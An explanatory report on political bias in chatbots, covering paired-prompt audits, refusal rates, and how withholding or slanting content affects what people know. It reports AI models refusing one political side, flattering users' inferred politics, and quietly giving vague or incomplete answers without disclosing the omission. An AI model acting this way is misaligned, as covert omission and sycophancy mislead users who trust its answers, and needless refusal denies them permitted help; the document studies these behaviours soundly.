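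### The same request from both sides

Paired prompts avoid the problem in the 9% and 4.5% example. The researcher writes both requests, so differences in how the two sides' supporters behave can't affect the result. If the two requests match, any unequal treatment comes from the model or its rules.

Paired requests yield two measures that are easy to confuse, the mismatch rate and the net tilt. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, a model refuses only the left-wing request in 20 and only the right-wing request in 50. The mismatch rate is (20 + 50) / 1,000, or 7%. The net tilt is (50 − 20) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points against the right. If the model instead refused only the left-wing request in 35 pairs and only the right-wing request in another 35, the mismatch rate would still be 7%, but the model would be inconsistent without favoring either side.

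Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) applied the method to six models, using 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A pair counted as even-handed if both answers were helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so a pair with three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail.

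Six months later, Phan, Kim and colleagues ran Anthropic's published pairs on newer models for *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). Most of the researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that doesn't sell a chatbot.

| Developer | Anthropic, November 2025 | Phan and colleagues, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91% |
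| xAI | Grok 4, 96% | Grok 4.3, 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 95%; Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% | Claude Opus 4.7, 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 89% | GPT-5.5, 90% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 66% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 82% |

Anthropic tested its own products and used one of them as the grader, but it ranked two rivals higher, and the outside run put its newer model in about the same place. Differences of a few points mean little, partly because Anthropic gave Grok, Llama and Claude their usual system prompts but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Grok's fall is too large to dismiss, although a changed system prompt has sharply altered its behaviour before.

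The scores measure how often a model treated the two sides alike, but not which side it treated better when it didn't. Grok 4.3's 53% therefore doesn't show whether the model now favours the right.

Refusals were uncommon in Anthropic's test, ranging from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. In the think tank's test a few months earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 had refused 42% of Facebook posts. Anthropic's tasks were milder on the whole, and a test that provokes few refusals can't show a large gap in refusal rates between political sides.

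### Loaded questions and the person asking

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's test, took a different approach. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions covering 100 topics, each from five angles between "liberal charged" and "conservative charged". On the border, one charged question asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and its opposite number says that the country "is being invaded". A GPT-5 model graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, on five faults:

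- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without a good reason

Of the two older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Refusals were among the rarest faults. The models did well on neutral questions, worse on charged ones, and worst on charged liberal ones.

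OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show political bias. That is a percentage of all answers, including recipes and spreadsheet formulas. If, hypothetically, one answer in a hundred touches on politics, the estimate allows for bias in up to 1% of political answers.

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, objected that its researchers had obtained biased answers without using charged language. In one prompt, they asked whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown and demanded a one-word answer followed by an explanation. The wording is neutral, as the group says, but a one-word verdict leaves no room for balance. The prompt therefore tests which side a model picks when pressed to choose, rather than how it answers an ordinary question about the shutdown.

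A model may also adjust its answers to the asker's apparent politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models with hints about the asker's politics. A conservative hint moved answers to the right by 0.060 to 0.092 on the paper's scale, while a progressive hint moved them to the left by at most 0.017. This is probably because the models already answered as if the asker leaned left, so the progressive hint added little information. If so, part of the leftward slant that audits record is sycophancy toward the auditor, and a user who has mentioned voting Republican may get different answers. That wouldn't make the slant harmless, since most people don't mention their politics when they ask about a policy such as tariffs.

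### What readers see

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge the political slant of answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias. She adds that many models can take a more neutral stance when prompted to, and that more users trust the resulting answers.

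Democrats had no obvious motive to call the answers left-wing, so the finding is hard to attribute to partisan grievance. But readers of both parties may see even an accurate answer about what is warming the planet as left-wing, because people on the left usually give it. The study also examined answers rather than refusals, so it can't show whether models refuse one side more often.

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to the models behind several chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that ChatGPT mostly gave left-leaning arguments and Gemini usually gave both sides. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave a left-leaning argument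 twelve times as often as a right-leaning one, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

The *Post* had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. A replication posted on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, removed these conditions one after another. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

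| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As the *Post* reported | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| None of the *Post*'s instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Most Republicans wouldn't say yes, so a model's "no" is little evidence of a lean towards Democrats. The replication kept a question only if at least 30% of each party favoured the answer assigned to that party.

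GPT-5.5 still tilts left, though much less than the *Post*'s 80% suggests. Two newer models graded the remaining answers as a whole, counting framing, evidence and recommendations. They placed 67% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, though only 11% solidly so, and judged 81% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers balanced and 16% centre-left. GPT-5.5 usually gives both sides and then leans mildly towards one of them.

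### Eleven models in sixteen languages

Nearly all this evidence comes from English prompts about American politics. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages, including Greek and Swahili. Gemini 3 Flash graded 12,318 pairs of responses and found 14.5% of them uneven. It judged between 60% and 75% of pairs even on gender, immigration and climate change, and more than 82% on every other topic.

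When one answer in a pair was better, it supported the position 11.5 times as often as it opposed it. Supporting isn't always the left-wing side, since the positions included "defense operations" and "security measures" as well as "environmental policies". But on the three worst topics, support for the position usually does come from the left, which hints at a left-wing tilt. The imbalance could instead reflect a general tendency in models to avoid writing against things, and they did hedge the opposing side more in every language. Amayuelas and colleagues avoid assigning the positions to political sides, so their overall figures can't show which explanation is right.

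The researchers also asked each model for neutral passages and measured where these fell between two one-sided versions by the same model. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. Most of the variation wasn't systematic, because small changes in wording moved a passage further than changing the language or the model did.

### Choosing the pairs

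The people who write the pairs decide which subjects count as equivalent. Phan and colleagues wrote 50 pairs for a second test, matching socialism with capitalism, for example, and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. In their leading example, GPT-5.5 gave a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements.

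That treats two religions unequally. Whether it is political bias depends on whether the requests are comparable. Someone who accepts Waldron's argument about dignity might say they aren't, because Muslims, unlike Christians, are a small minority in America. That defence fails for criticism of a doctrine, which Waldron would allow. It is stronger if the criticism is likely to turn into abuse of people.

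The mix of topics matters as much as how the pairs are matched. Anthropic counted all its pairs equally and says a better test might weight topics by how much the public cares about them. A model that is uneven only on abortion and immigration could score in the high nineties, but voters who care mostly about those two subjects would not consider it even-handed.

Some pairs shouldn't come out equal. An honest model can give much stronger evidence against a link between vaccines and autism than for one, and a grader that looks for similarly strong evidence on both sides would mark it down. This may explain part of the unevenness on climate change, though it explains less on gender and immigration, where more of the argument is about values. The replication on LessWrong makes the same point about tariffs, which most economists think are harmful and Republicans have recently come to favour.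 It also cites a 2024 finding that training a model only to recognise truth tended to make it lean modestly to the left.

A developer can also excuse almost any political tilt by saying that the facts favour one party. One check is to separate requests for evidence, where the developer should judge answers by their accuracy, from requests for arguments about what the country ought to do, where it can fairly expect equal skill for both sides.

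### Who grades the graders

Researchers have thousands of pairs to grade, so they rely on models, which may share the slant they are supposed to detect. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time. People grading a similar test agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The models' agreement shows that they grade consistently, but two models trained on much the same text could both overlook the same slant.

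GPT-5 and Claude also applied the grading instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the gap between them was widest for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one said only that the issue was complex, while Claude failed the pair because that answer didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether a bland, evasive answer counts as helpful.

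Amayuelas and colleagues compared three judges from different developers on the same pairs, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 86% to 97% depending on the judge. The judges agreed on which topics scored worst and which side was treated better. The topic rankings and the direction of bias are therefore more reliable than the percentages, and a developer that advertises a 95% score should say which judge it used.

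### Unequal refusal and slanted answers

A model can answer requests from both political sides and still write better for one. Phan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check their own 50 pairs for slanted framing, using a list of 38 techniques that included selective caveats and loaded wording. No leading model scored above 47% for consistent framing. GPT-5.5 gave itself 38%, although it had scored 90% on Anthropic's pairs in a test that was far less strict about tone.

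They also report a "Helpfulness Consistency" score, which averages the judge's separate marks for each answer. Despite its name, the score is an imperfect measure of equal treatment, because a model that is only half-helpful to both sides gets a middling score even though it treats them identically. Anthropic's system prompt for even-handedness made Claude's framing more balanced and its answers less helpful, by about the same amount, so a developer can apparently make a model more balanced by making it hedge more.

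Outright one-sided refusal now looks fairly rare in American English. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a model for businesses, tested six models on 556 sets of matched prompts and found mismatched refusals in fewer than 5% of cases for every model. Amayuelas and colleagues confirmed only 790 refusals among about 74,000 passages. Refusals to argue against a position outnumbered refusals to argue for one by nearly three to one, but three of the eleven models produced most of them.

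Some models still refuse unevenly depending on the country involved. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 14% and 22% of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%. Excluding those pairs greatly reduced the two models' bias scores, which means that much of the apparent slant in their analysis came from unequal refusal.

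Four of the models that Amayuelas and colleagues tested refused at most one request in 6,720. Like the other models, they still treated political sides less evenly on gender, immigration and climate change than on other topics, so reducing refusals won't remove that imbalance.

But a slanted answer can set out both sides' cases before preferring one, and it suppresses content only when it leaves a case out. In the LessWrong replication, on questions that actually divide the parties, 21% of GPT-5.5's answers gave right-leaning arguments no substantive treatment, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 always gave them some. At most 3% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only the right's case.

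## What does withholding controversial content do to public knowledge?

Nobody seems to have measured how much chatbots' refusals change what the public knows. Withholding an answer could leave people ignorant, send them to other sources, reduce the spread of falsehoods, or change how much they trust the system. Much of the evidence on the first three effects comes from studies of Chinese internet censorship and American social media, which differ from chatbots in important ways. Researchers have studied the effect on trust using AI systems themselves, but mostly in short online experiments.

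### Do people stay uninformed?

Mill predicted that people who never hear their views contested will forget the reasons for them. That is hard to test, but economists have tested the simpler question of whether people learn what a censor has kept from them once they can.

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Free access alone did not lead students to look up politically sensitive information. Students who were also temporarily encouraged to read blocked news did read it, and many continued after the encouragement stopped. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong.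 They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government, but passed on little of what they learned.

The students had lacked interest as well as access. "We have to carefully think about the demand for information too," Yang told the American Economic Association.

A chatbot's refusal leaves the rest of the web untouched, so it should do much less damage than China's censorship of nearly all its domestic media. The best evidence on this comes from a British experiment reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,147 people used either a chatbot or a search engine to research political topics such as immigration and climate change. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. The search engine users took twenty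 minutes on average, and the chatbot users took about two minutes less.

Someone whose chatbot won't discuss immigration could therefore search the web and lose little but time. But Luettgau and colleagues told their participants to do the research, and a user who is only mildly curious may give up after a refusal, much as most of Chen and Yang's students didn't bother to look.

It also matters how many people a refusal reaches. In a survey after the 2024 British general election, Luettgau and colleagues found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information before the election. Political questions are still a small share of what people ask chatbots. Velez and colleagues, who ran the eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion, report that 0.3% of conversations on their platform concerned immigration and 0.04% concerned abortion. They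 also cite Anthropic data showing that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

An open refusal to discuss abortion would therefore affect few users in any given week. Velez and colleagues expect users who bring up politics to be unusually interested in it, and these users presumably have other sources.

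### Do people look elsewhere?

Censorship can also backfire. In September 2014, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which millions of people there used. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that many of them learned to evade the block. The tools they used also gave them access to Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years, and some users who had shown no interest in politics began to discuss protests there. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, report that early in the pandemic people similarly evaded censorship to follow the crisis and came across sensitive material unrelated to it.

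In both cases people knew they were missing something they wanted. Hobbs and Roberts expect a backlash mainly when censorship is sudden and blunt. A chatbot that abruptly stops answering questions about abortion fits that description better than one that has never answered them. Switching chatbots is also far easier than evading China's firewall, so more people would probably do it.

Data on how many people switch are hard to find, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues showed 480 Americans a chatbot's answers to 20 questions that could be innocent or malicious, such as a request for classic jokes. A flat refusal reduced people's willingness to use the chatbot again more than any other kind of response. But what people say about future use may not match what they do. Velez and colleagues found that users of their quietly slanted chatbot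 were less willing than a control group to keep using it (by 0.113 standard deviations), though they had sent about as many messages as the control group during the experiment.

People may not look for hidden material even when it is one click away. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) examines Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, which hid some offensive comments but let users reveal them with a switch. People used the switch less than 1% of the times they saw it. That may only show that few people want to read their neighbours' insults. The finding may not apply to chatbots, because a user who has just asked for an argument has shown that he wants to read it.

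### Does less falsehood circulate?

The best case for withholding is that it reduces the spread of false claims. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had been spreading misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (*Nature*, 2024) tracked a panel of more than 500,000 active users and found that less misinformation circulated afterwards. About 650 people in the panel had shared material from QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and within two weeks only about 200 were still doing so.

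The attack also changed what people posted that month, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the removals caused. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming accounts after the January 6th insurrection at the US Capitol* notes that earlier research on removing accounts was contradictory, though some of it suggests that removals can reduce harm even if the removed users move to other platforms.

Hiding posts can be less effective than removing the people who write them. Grüning and Katsaros report two randomised trials on Nextdoor with 100,000 users each. In the second, Nextdoor hid posts and comments that a classifier rated as toxic, and users in the test group saw 95% fewer offensive posts. The filter had no detectable effect on how often users visited, how much they read, or what they wrote, including how many offensive posts they wrote. The trials didn't measure users' beliefs.

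These results apply only partly to chatbots. Twitter's removals stopped prolific accounts from reaching large audiences. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is refusing to mass-produce false posts for someone who plans to publish them. When a user privately asks whether the moon landings were fake, there is no audience to protect, and the answer may correct a false belief.

Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. *Just the Facts* (2026) raises the possibility that part of this effect comes from how researchers measured belief. In the original design, people explained their evidence at length before they first rated their belief, and explaining a belief can expose gaps in it.

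A second line of research found that conversations with AI had large effects on economic misconceptions. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on an issue such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation while staying truthful. Among participants who were not warned about bias, 34% gave up the misconception entirely or switched sides.

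In these experiments the chatbot's task was to persuade, so an ordinary answer might be less persuasive. Still, a developer whose model avoids conspiracy theories because they are controversial gives up a chance to correct them, and believers will probably ask someone who agrees with them instead.

### What do people make of a refusal?

Users dislike refusals more than wrong answers. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 Americans rate 18 responses each. Some were correct, some contained invented facts, and in most groups two or four were refusals. People were most satisfied with the correct answers, less satisfied with the invented ones, which they rated as less accurate, and least satisfied with the refusals.

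Satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving a reason raised the average to 1.9 when two of the 18 responses were refusals. When four of the 18 were refusals, giving a reason raised it only to 1.4, a change that could be due to chance.

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that refusing some questions makes people trust a chatbot's other answers more. People whose chatbot sometimes refused rated its remaining answers as no more or less accurate than did people whose chatbot never refused. However, the chatbot gave only a lack of good information as its reason for refusing, and the researchers left out polarising subjects. A refusal to write about reparations is more like a moral judgement of the request. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research by Pasch, who found that users heavily penalise refusals on ethical grounds.

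None of these experiments tested whether a refusal changes what people believe about the withheld claim. In theory it could move them either way, depending on why they think the developer refused. Let *t* be the probability that a user gives to a claim beforehand, *a* the chance (as she sees it) that the chatbot would refuse if the claim were true, and *b* the chance that it would refuse if the claim were false. After a refusal, she should believe the claim with probability

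*ta* / (*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*)

Suppose two people each think it 50% likely that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, and a chatbot refuses to argue that it did. One assumes that developers mostly block falsehoods. She puts the chance of a refusal at 40% if the virus leaked and 80% if it didn't, so her belief falls to 33%. The other assumes that developers hide embarrassing truths. He reverses those figures, and his belief rises to 67%. They now disagree, although the refusal gave neither of them any evidence about the virus. If they had thought a refusal equally likely in both cases, they would both have stayed at 50%.

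What people assume when a chatbot refuses to answer probably depends on their politics. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected 208,152 ratings of AI answers from 7,434 people. For every model except Grok, liberals on average approved of the default answers more than conservatives did. Conservatives who already think a chatbot is biased against them have more reason to take its refusal as proof that it is hiding something.

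That suspicion can also make accurate answers less persuasive. Before the conversation about economics, DiGiuseppe and Robison told some people that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message, which also linked OpenAI's chief executive to a politician from that party, reduced the chatbot's effect on their misconceptions by 28%. The share who gave up the misconception fell from 34% to 22%. These people wrote and argued more, and trusted AI slightly less afterwards.

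If one-sided refusals give users the same impression of bias as that message, a model that refuses to write a conservative essay will also be less able to correct conservatives' mistakes. Nobody has tested whether refusals make users think a model is biased, but it seems plausible, since a refused user can ask for the opposite essay and see whether the model writes it.

### What a chatbot says instead

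When a chatbot withholds something, it usually says something else instead, which can also influence people. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 given liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. In one task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the other, they acted as a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare.

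People tended to move towards the chatbot's side, even when it was not their own. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

All three versions used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, but differed in what they emphasised. The conservative version, for example, talked more about security and the liberal one more about equality. A model can therefore influence people through its choice of what to mention, which is also how soft suppression works.

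The neutral version had an effect too. Although it declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a test of political ideology, it moved members of both parties to the left on subjects that liberals usually support. A model's explanations can therefore influence people even when a filter stops it from giving opinions.

Fisher and colleagues used an old model and measured opinions immediately afterwards. Velez and colleagues found that the hidden slant they tested had only a small effect in ordinary use. Luettgau and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side did not change which factual statements people believed. Slanted answers may matter most when the question is unfamiliar and the user must make a judgement rather than check a fact.

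Cautious wording can also affect what people take from an answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 304 people, found that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. When the AI expressed low confidence, people more often misread which side it supported. A heavily hedged answer can therefore mislead a user even if every sentence in it is accurate.

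Recognising a slant doesn't reliably protect people. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, just over half of those who used a biased version noticed the bias, and it seems to have influenced them as much as those who didn't, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about questions such as the death penalty while an AI assistant suggested how to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, most of them didn't notice, and warning them before or after made no difference.

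By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation helped, and the warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment clearly helped too. Perhaps people can argue with a chatbot that openly disagrees with them, but not with a suggestion that is already part of their own sentence.

### Does everyone end up thinking alike?

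If many people consult one model and each moves a little towards its position, their opinions will become more alike. Suppose one person rates a policy at 20 out of 100, another rates it at 80, and the model's answers favour 60. If each moves a tenth of the way towards the model, they end up at 24 and 78, and the gap shrinks from 60 points to 54. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the concern that a biased model with enough users could shift a whole population's position on a policy.

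The result depends on people using the same model. If the first person chose a model that favoured 0 and the second chose one that favoured 100, the same pull would leave them at 18 and 82, further apart than before. Refusals could have this effect if they drove conservatives to one company's model and liberals to another's.

The experiments on biased chatbots and writing assistants show that the individual steps in this argument can happen. But the experiments last minutes or hours, and the participants weren't a community whose members go on talking to each other and reading other things. These experiments can't show whether shared models have narrowed the range of opinion in any country.

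### Why hidden omissions should do more damage

A hidden omission can persuade a user that nothing is missing. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that a candidate has faced a serious accusation of fraud. She asks a chatbot about him, believing that it mentions 90% of such accusations and never invents one. The answer doesn't mention any. She should now put the chance at about 4%, because an accusation's absence from a nearly complete source is good evidence that there wasn't one. But if a filter makes the model mention only half of such accusations, the chance is actually about 18%. She reasoned correctly from what she believed about the chatbot, but the filter has made her far too confident that he hasn't been accused.

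If the chatbot had instead refused to discuss any candidate, she would still be at 30% and would know she needed another source. So trust makes hidden omissions worse but makes little difference to a refusal that covers every candidate.

The best evidence that one-sided answers have lasting effects is a smaller trial that Velez and colleagues ran before their main experiment. They paid 2,922 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or set out its advantages and drawbacks. Those who got the favourable version were 0.168 standard deviations more positive about social media than those who got the balanced one, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101. The instructions were for a more positive view, not for leaving out particular facts, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of omission.

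Notice may also affect how authors behave on social media. Grüning and Katsaros describe earlier research on Facebook, which told people when it removed their comments but not when it only hid them. Removal made authors less likely to post similar comments, while hiding had no significant effect. Either the removal or the notice could have caused the difference.

Users' preferences give developers an incentive to hide omissions. Zheng and colleagues compared four ways of declining a request, including a flat refusal and a refusal with reasons. People most liked the method the researchers call partial compliance, in which the model sounds cooperative but gives a deliberately vague or incomplete answer and never says that it is declining. This hurt people's opinion of the chatbot less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The researchers recommend it as a way to handle risky requests without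 annoying people. That may be sensible for a request about how to hurt someone. For a question about reparations, it would be soft suppression, and the developer would get better ratings for it.

The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested rarely did this, partly because the systems that score answers during training rated it poorly. But models do leave out important facts for other reasons. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants that remembered something about a user, such as a preference for short answers. Depending on the model, the assistant left out between 7% and 49% of the facts the user needed for a decision, without saying so. Nobody intended to censor anything, and the user would usually have had no way to tell that facts were missing.

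### The experiment that is missing

No published field experiment appears to have changed a chatbot's filter for some users and then measured what they knew. Velez and colleagues came closest, but they added an argument to the chatbot's answers rather than removing one.

A study could apply the same approach to a chatbot that people use for months. The researchers would choose a few disputed subjects, such as rent control and nuclear power, and randomly assign each user to one of four versions of the chatbot.

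| Version | What it does on the chosen subjects |
|---|---|
| Full answer | Explains both sides and writes for either |
| Open refusal | Declines and says so |
| Hidden omission | Answers, but leaves out one side's best argument |
| Disclosed omission | Gives the same incomplete answer and says that something is missing |

Comparing the first two would show what people lose when the chatbot refuses, and comparing the last two would show the effect of disclosure, since the content is otherwise identical. At the end, and again some months later, the researchers would test whether participants could state each side's best argument, which is closer to Mill's concern than a quiz on facts. They would also ask participants how confident they were and whether they thought the chatbot was biased, and, with permission, record whether participants had gone to other websites or chatbots.

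An average effect on knowledge would be hard to detect, mainly because most people would never ask about rent control. Velez and colleagues, with 2,566 people at the end of their study, could measure an average effect with a standard error of 0.018 standard deviations. An effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Suppose that 4% of users run into the filter and each loses 0.3 standard deviations of knowledge. The average loss across all users is then only 0.012 standard deviations. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the study would need roughly 45,000 people to detect that loss.

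Chen and Yang's method could avoid this problem. If the researchers encouraged people to ask about the chosen subjects, and 60% then ran into the filter, the average loss would be 0.18 and about 200 people would be enough for each comparison. But this would measure the harm to people who ask, not to the public, most of whom don't. Measuring both requires encouraging one random group to ask and leaving another alone.

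Hiding the omission would also deceive participants, so the researchers would need to get consent in general terms beforehand, explain the study fully afterwards, and choose topics on which a few months of ignorance would hurt nobody. They should finish before any vote on those topics. A university could afford the smaller study. The larger one probably needs a developer's cooperation, but its size is feasible, since each of the Nextdoor trials had more than twice as many participants.

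## What can a developer do instead of refusing?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a Facebook post arguing that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. The developer may fear that the post will mislead readers or stir up hostility towards people of Chinese descent. Instead of having the model refuse, the developer could have it explain the argument, write the post with corrections, or follow a setting that the user or a business has chosen.

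The claim that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory is unproven but not absurd. In June 2025 an advisory group of the World Health Organization said that most available evidence pointed to a natural origin in animals. It could not rule out a leak, partly because China had not shared information the group had asked for. In January 2025 the CIA had judged a leak more likely, with low confidence, while some other American agencies leaned towards an animal origin.

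### Six responses to the same request

| Response | What the user gets | Harm that remains | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | An apology | None from this answer, but he can write the post himself | He may think the developer is hiding something |
| Explain the view without endorsing it | A summary of the case for a leak | Little, though he could turn the summary into a post | He still doesn't have what he asked for |
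| Write it and note the opposing case | A post, with the case for an animal origin underneath | He can delete the note before posting | Preaching, or false balance |
| Write it with a factual correction | A post without false claims, and a list of what the model changed | A true post can still feed hostility | The model may "correct" something that was right |
| Follow a setting | Whatever he or the business running the chatbot chose | Depends on the setting | The setting may be one-sided, and he may not know about it |
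| Refuse and name the rule | An apology and a rule he can look up | The same as for a plain refusal | The model may name the wrong rule |

An explanation is the right response to a user who asks why people believe there was a leak, but if he asked for a post, it is a substitute and should be labeled as one. Otherwise he has to work out from several paragraphs of "proponents claim" that the chatbot has declined to write the post.

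If the model writes the post, it can put the opposing case in a note underneath. Including it in the post would spoil the argument the user asked for. He can still learn from the note that many of the earliest known cases clustered around a market that sold live animals. His readers won't see the note unless he keeps it, but they can reply to the post, as they could if he had written it himself.

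Such notes become preachy when a model adds them to every response. A user who asks for ten versions of the post doesn't need the same paragraph about the market ten times, so a model could give the note once per conversation. Overuse is a real risk, since Yu and colleagues found that chatbots now handle challenged books mostly by adding warnings rather than by refusing.

Automatic notes can also create false balance. Two equally long paragraphs are defensible for the origin of COVID-19, where experts disagree, but would be misleading for the claim that 5G phone masts caused it. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* describes vague both-sidesism as a common way for institutions to avoid looking biased, and would rather have models distinguish facts from values. Where the virus came from is a question of fact, so a note should give the strength of the evidence. Whether China should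 pay compensation if it leaked from a lab is partly a question of values, so the model should set out the competing arguments.

A factual correction needn't weaken the post much. The Wuhan Institute of Virology did study bat coronaviruses, the closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2 live in bats more than a thousand kilometres from Wuhan, and China has withheld early data. A user can make a good case for a lab leak with those facts. If he also wants the post to say that the virus's genome proves somebody engineered it, the model should leave that out and tell him why.

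A model that corrects its users may be mistaken, as may the authority it relies on. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, and it dropped the rule that May because investigations were continuing. A chatbot trained to enforce the February rule would have "corrected" users on a question that officials were about to reopen. A model should therefore list its corrections separately, so that the user can check them and object.

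For this request, the best response is an accurate post with a short note underneath about the uncertainty. It gives the user what he asked for and is less likely to lead to people being misled than a refusal, because a refused user may write the version about the engineered genome himself. Beyond leaving out insults, it does little about hostility towards people of Chinese descent, but neither would a refusal.

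### Who chooses the setting?

A setting lets different people get different answers, but somebody has to decide whose choice takes priority. OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions in its Model Spec by five levels of authority:

1. **Root:** OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System:** rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by the user's age.
3. **Developer:** instructions from a business that builds a product on the model.
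4. **User:** instructions from the person typing.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can override. If a user asks for a realistic pirate, for example, the model may swear.

A school could therefore instruct its chatbot not to write political posts, and pupils could not override the instruction. OpenAI gives businesses this freedom because it expects those with overly strict rules to lose customers. That is a reasonable expectation for a writing app with a dozen competitors, but not for the one chatbot that a school or company has installed, because the pupils or employees who use it didn't choose it.

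One-sided settings are a more serious problem. McKay writes in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* that businesses may customise the model but may not have it feign neutrality while it pushes an agenda. So a political party could openly run a chatbot that argues for a leak, but a news site could not advertise an impartial chatbot and secretly instruct it to dismiss the idea. Readers would have trouble detecting a breach because they can't see the site's instructions.

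OpenAI notes that businesses using its models may be unaware of the system messages it adds. The Oversight Board warns that a restriction in an underlying model can also be much harder to override than one a business adds. A school can restrict a permissive model with a one-sentence instruction, but a publisher of political satire may be unable to loosen a strict one. Settings therefore work best when the developer trains a fairly permissive model and lets businesses restrict it for their own purposes.

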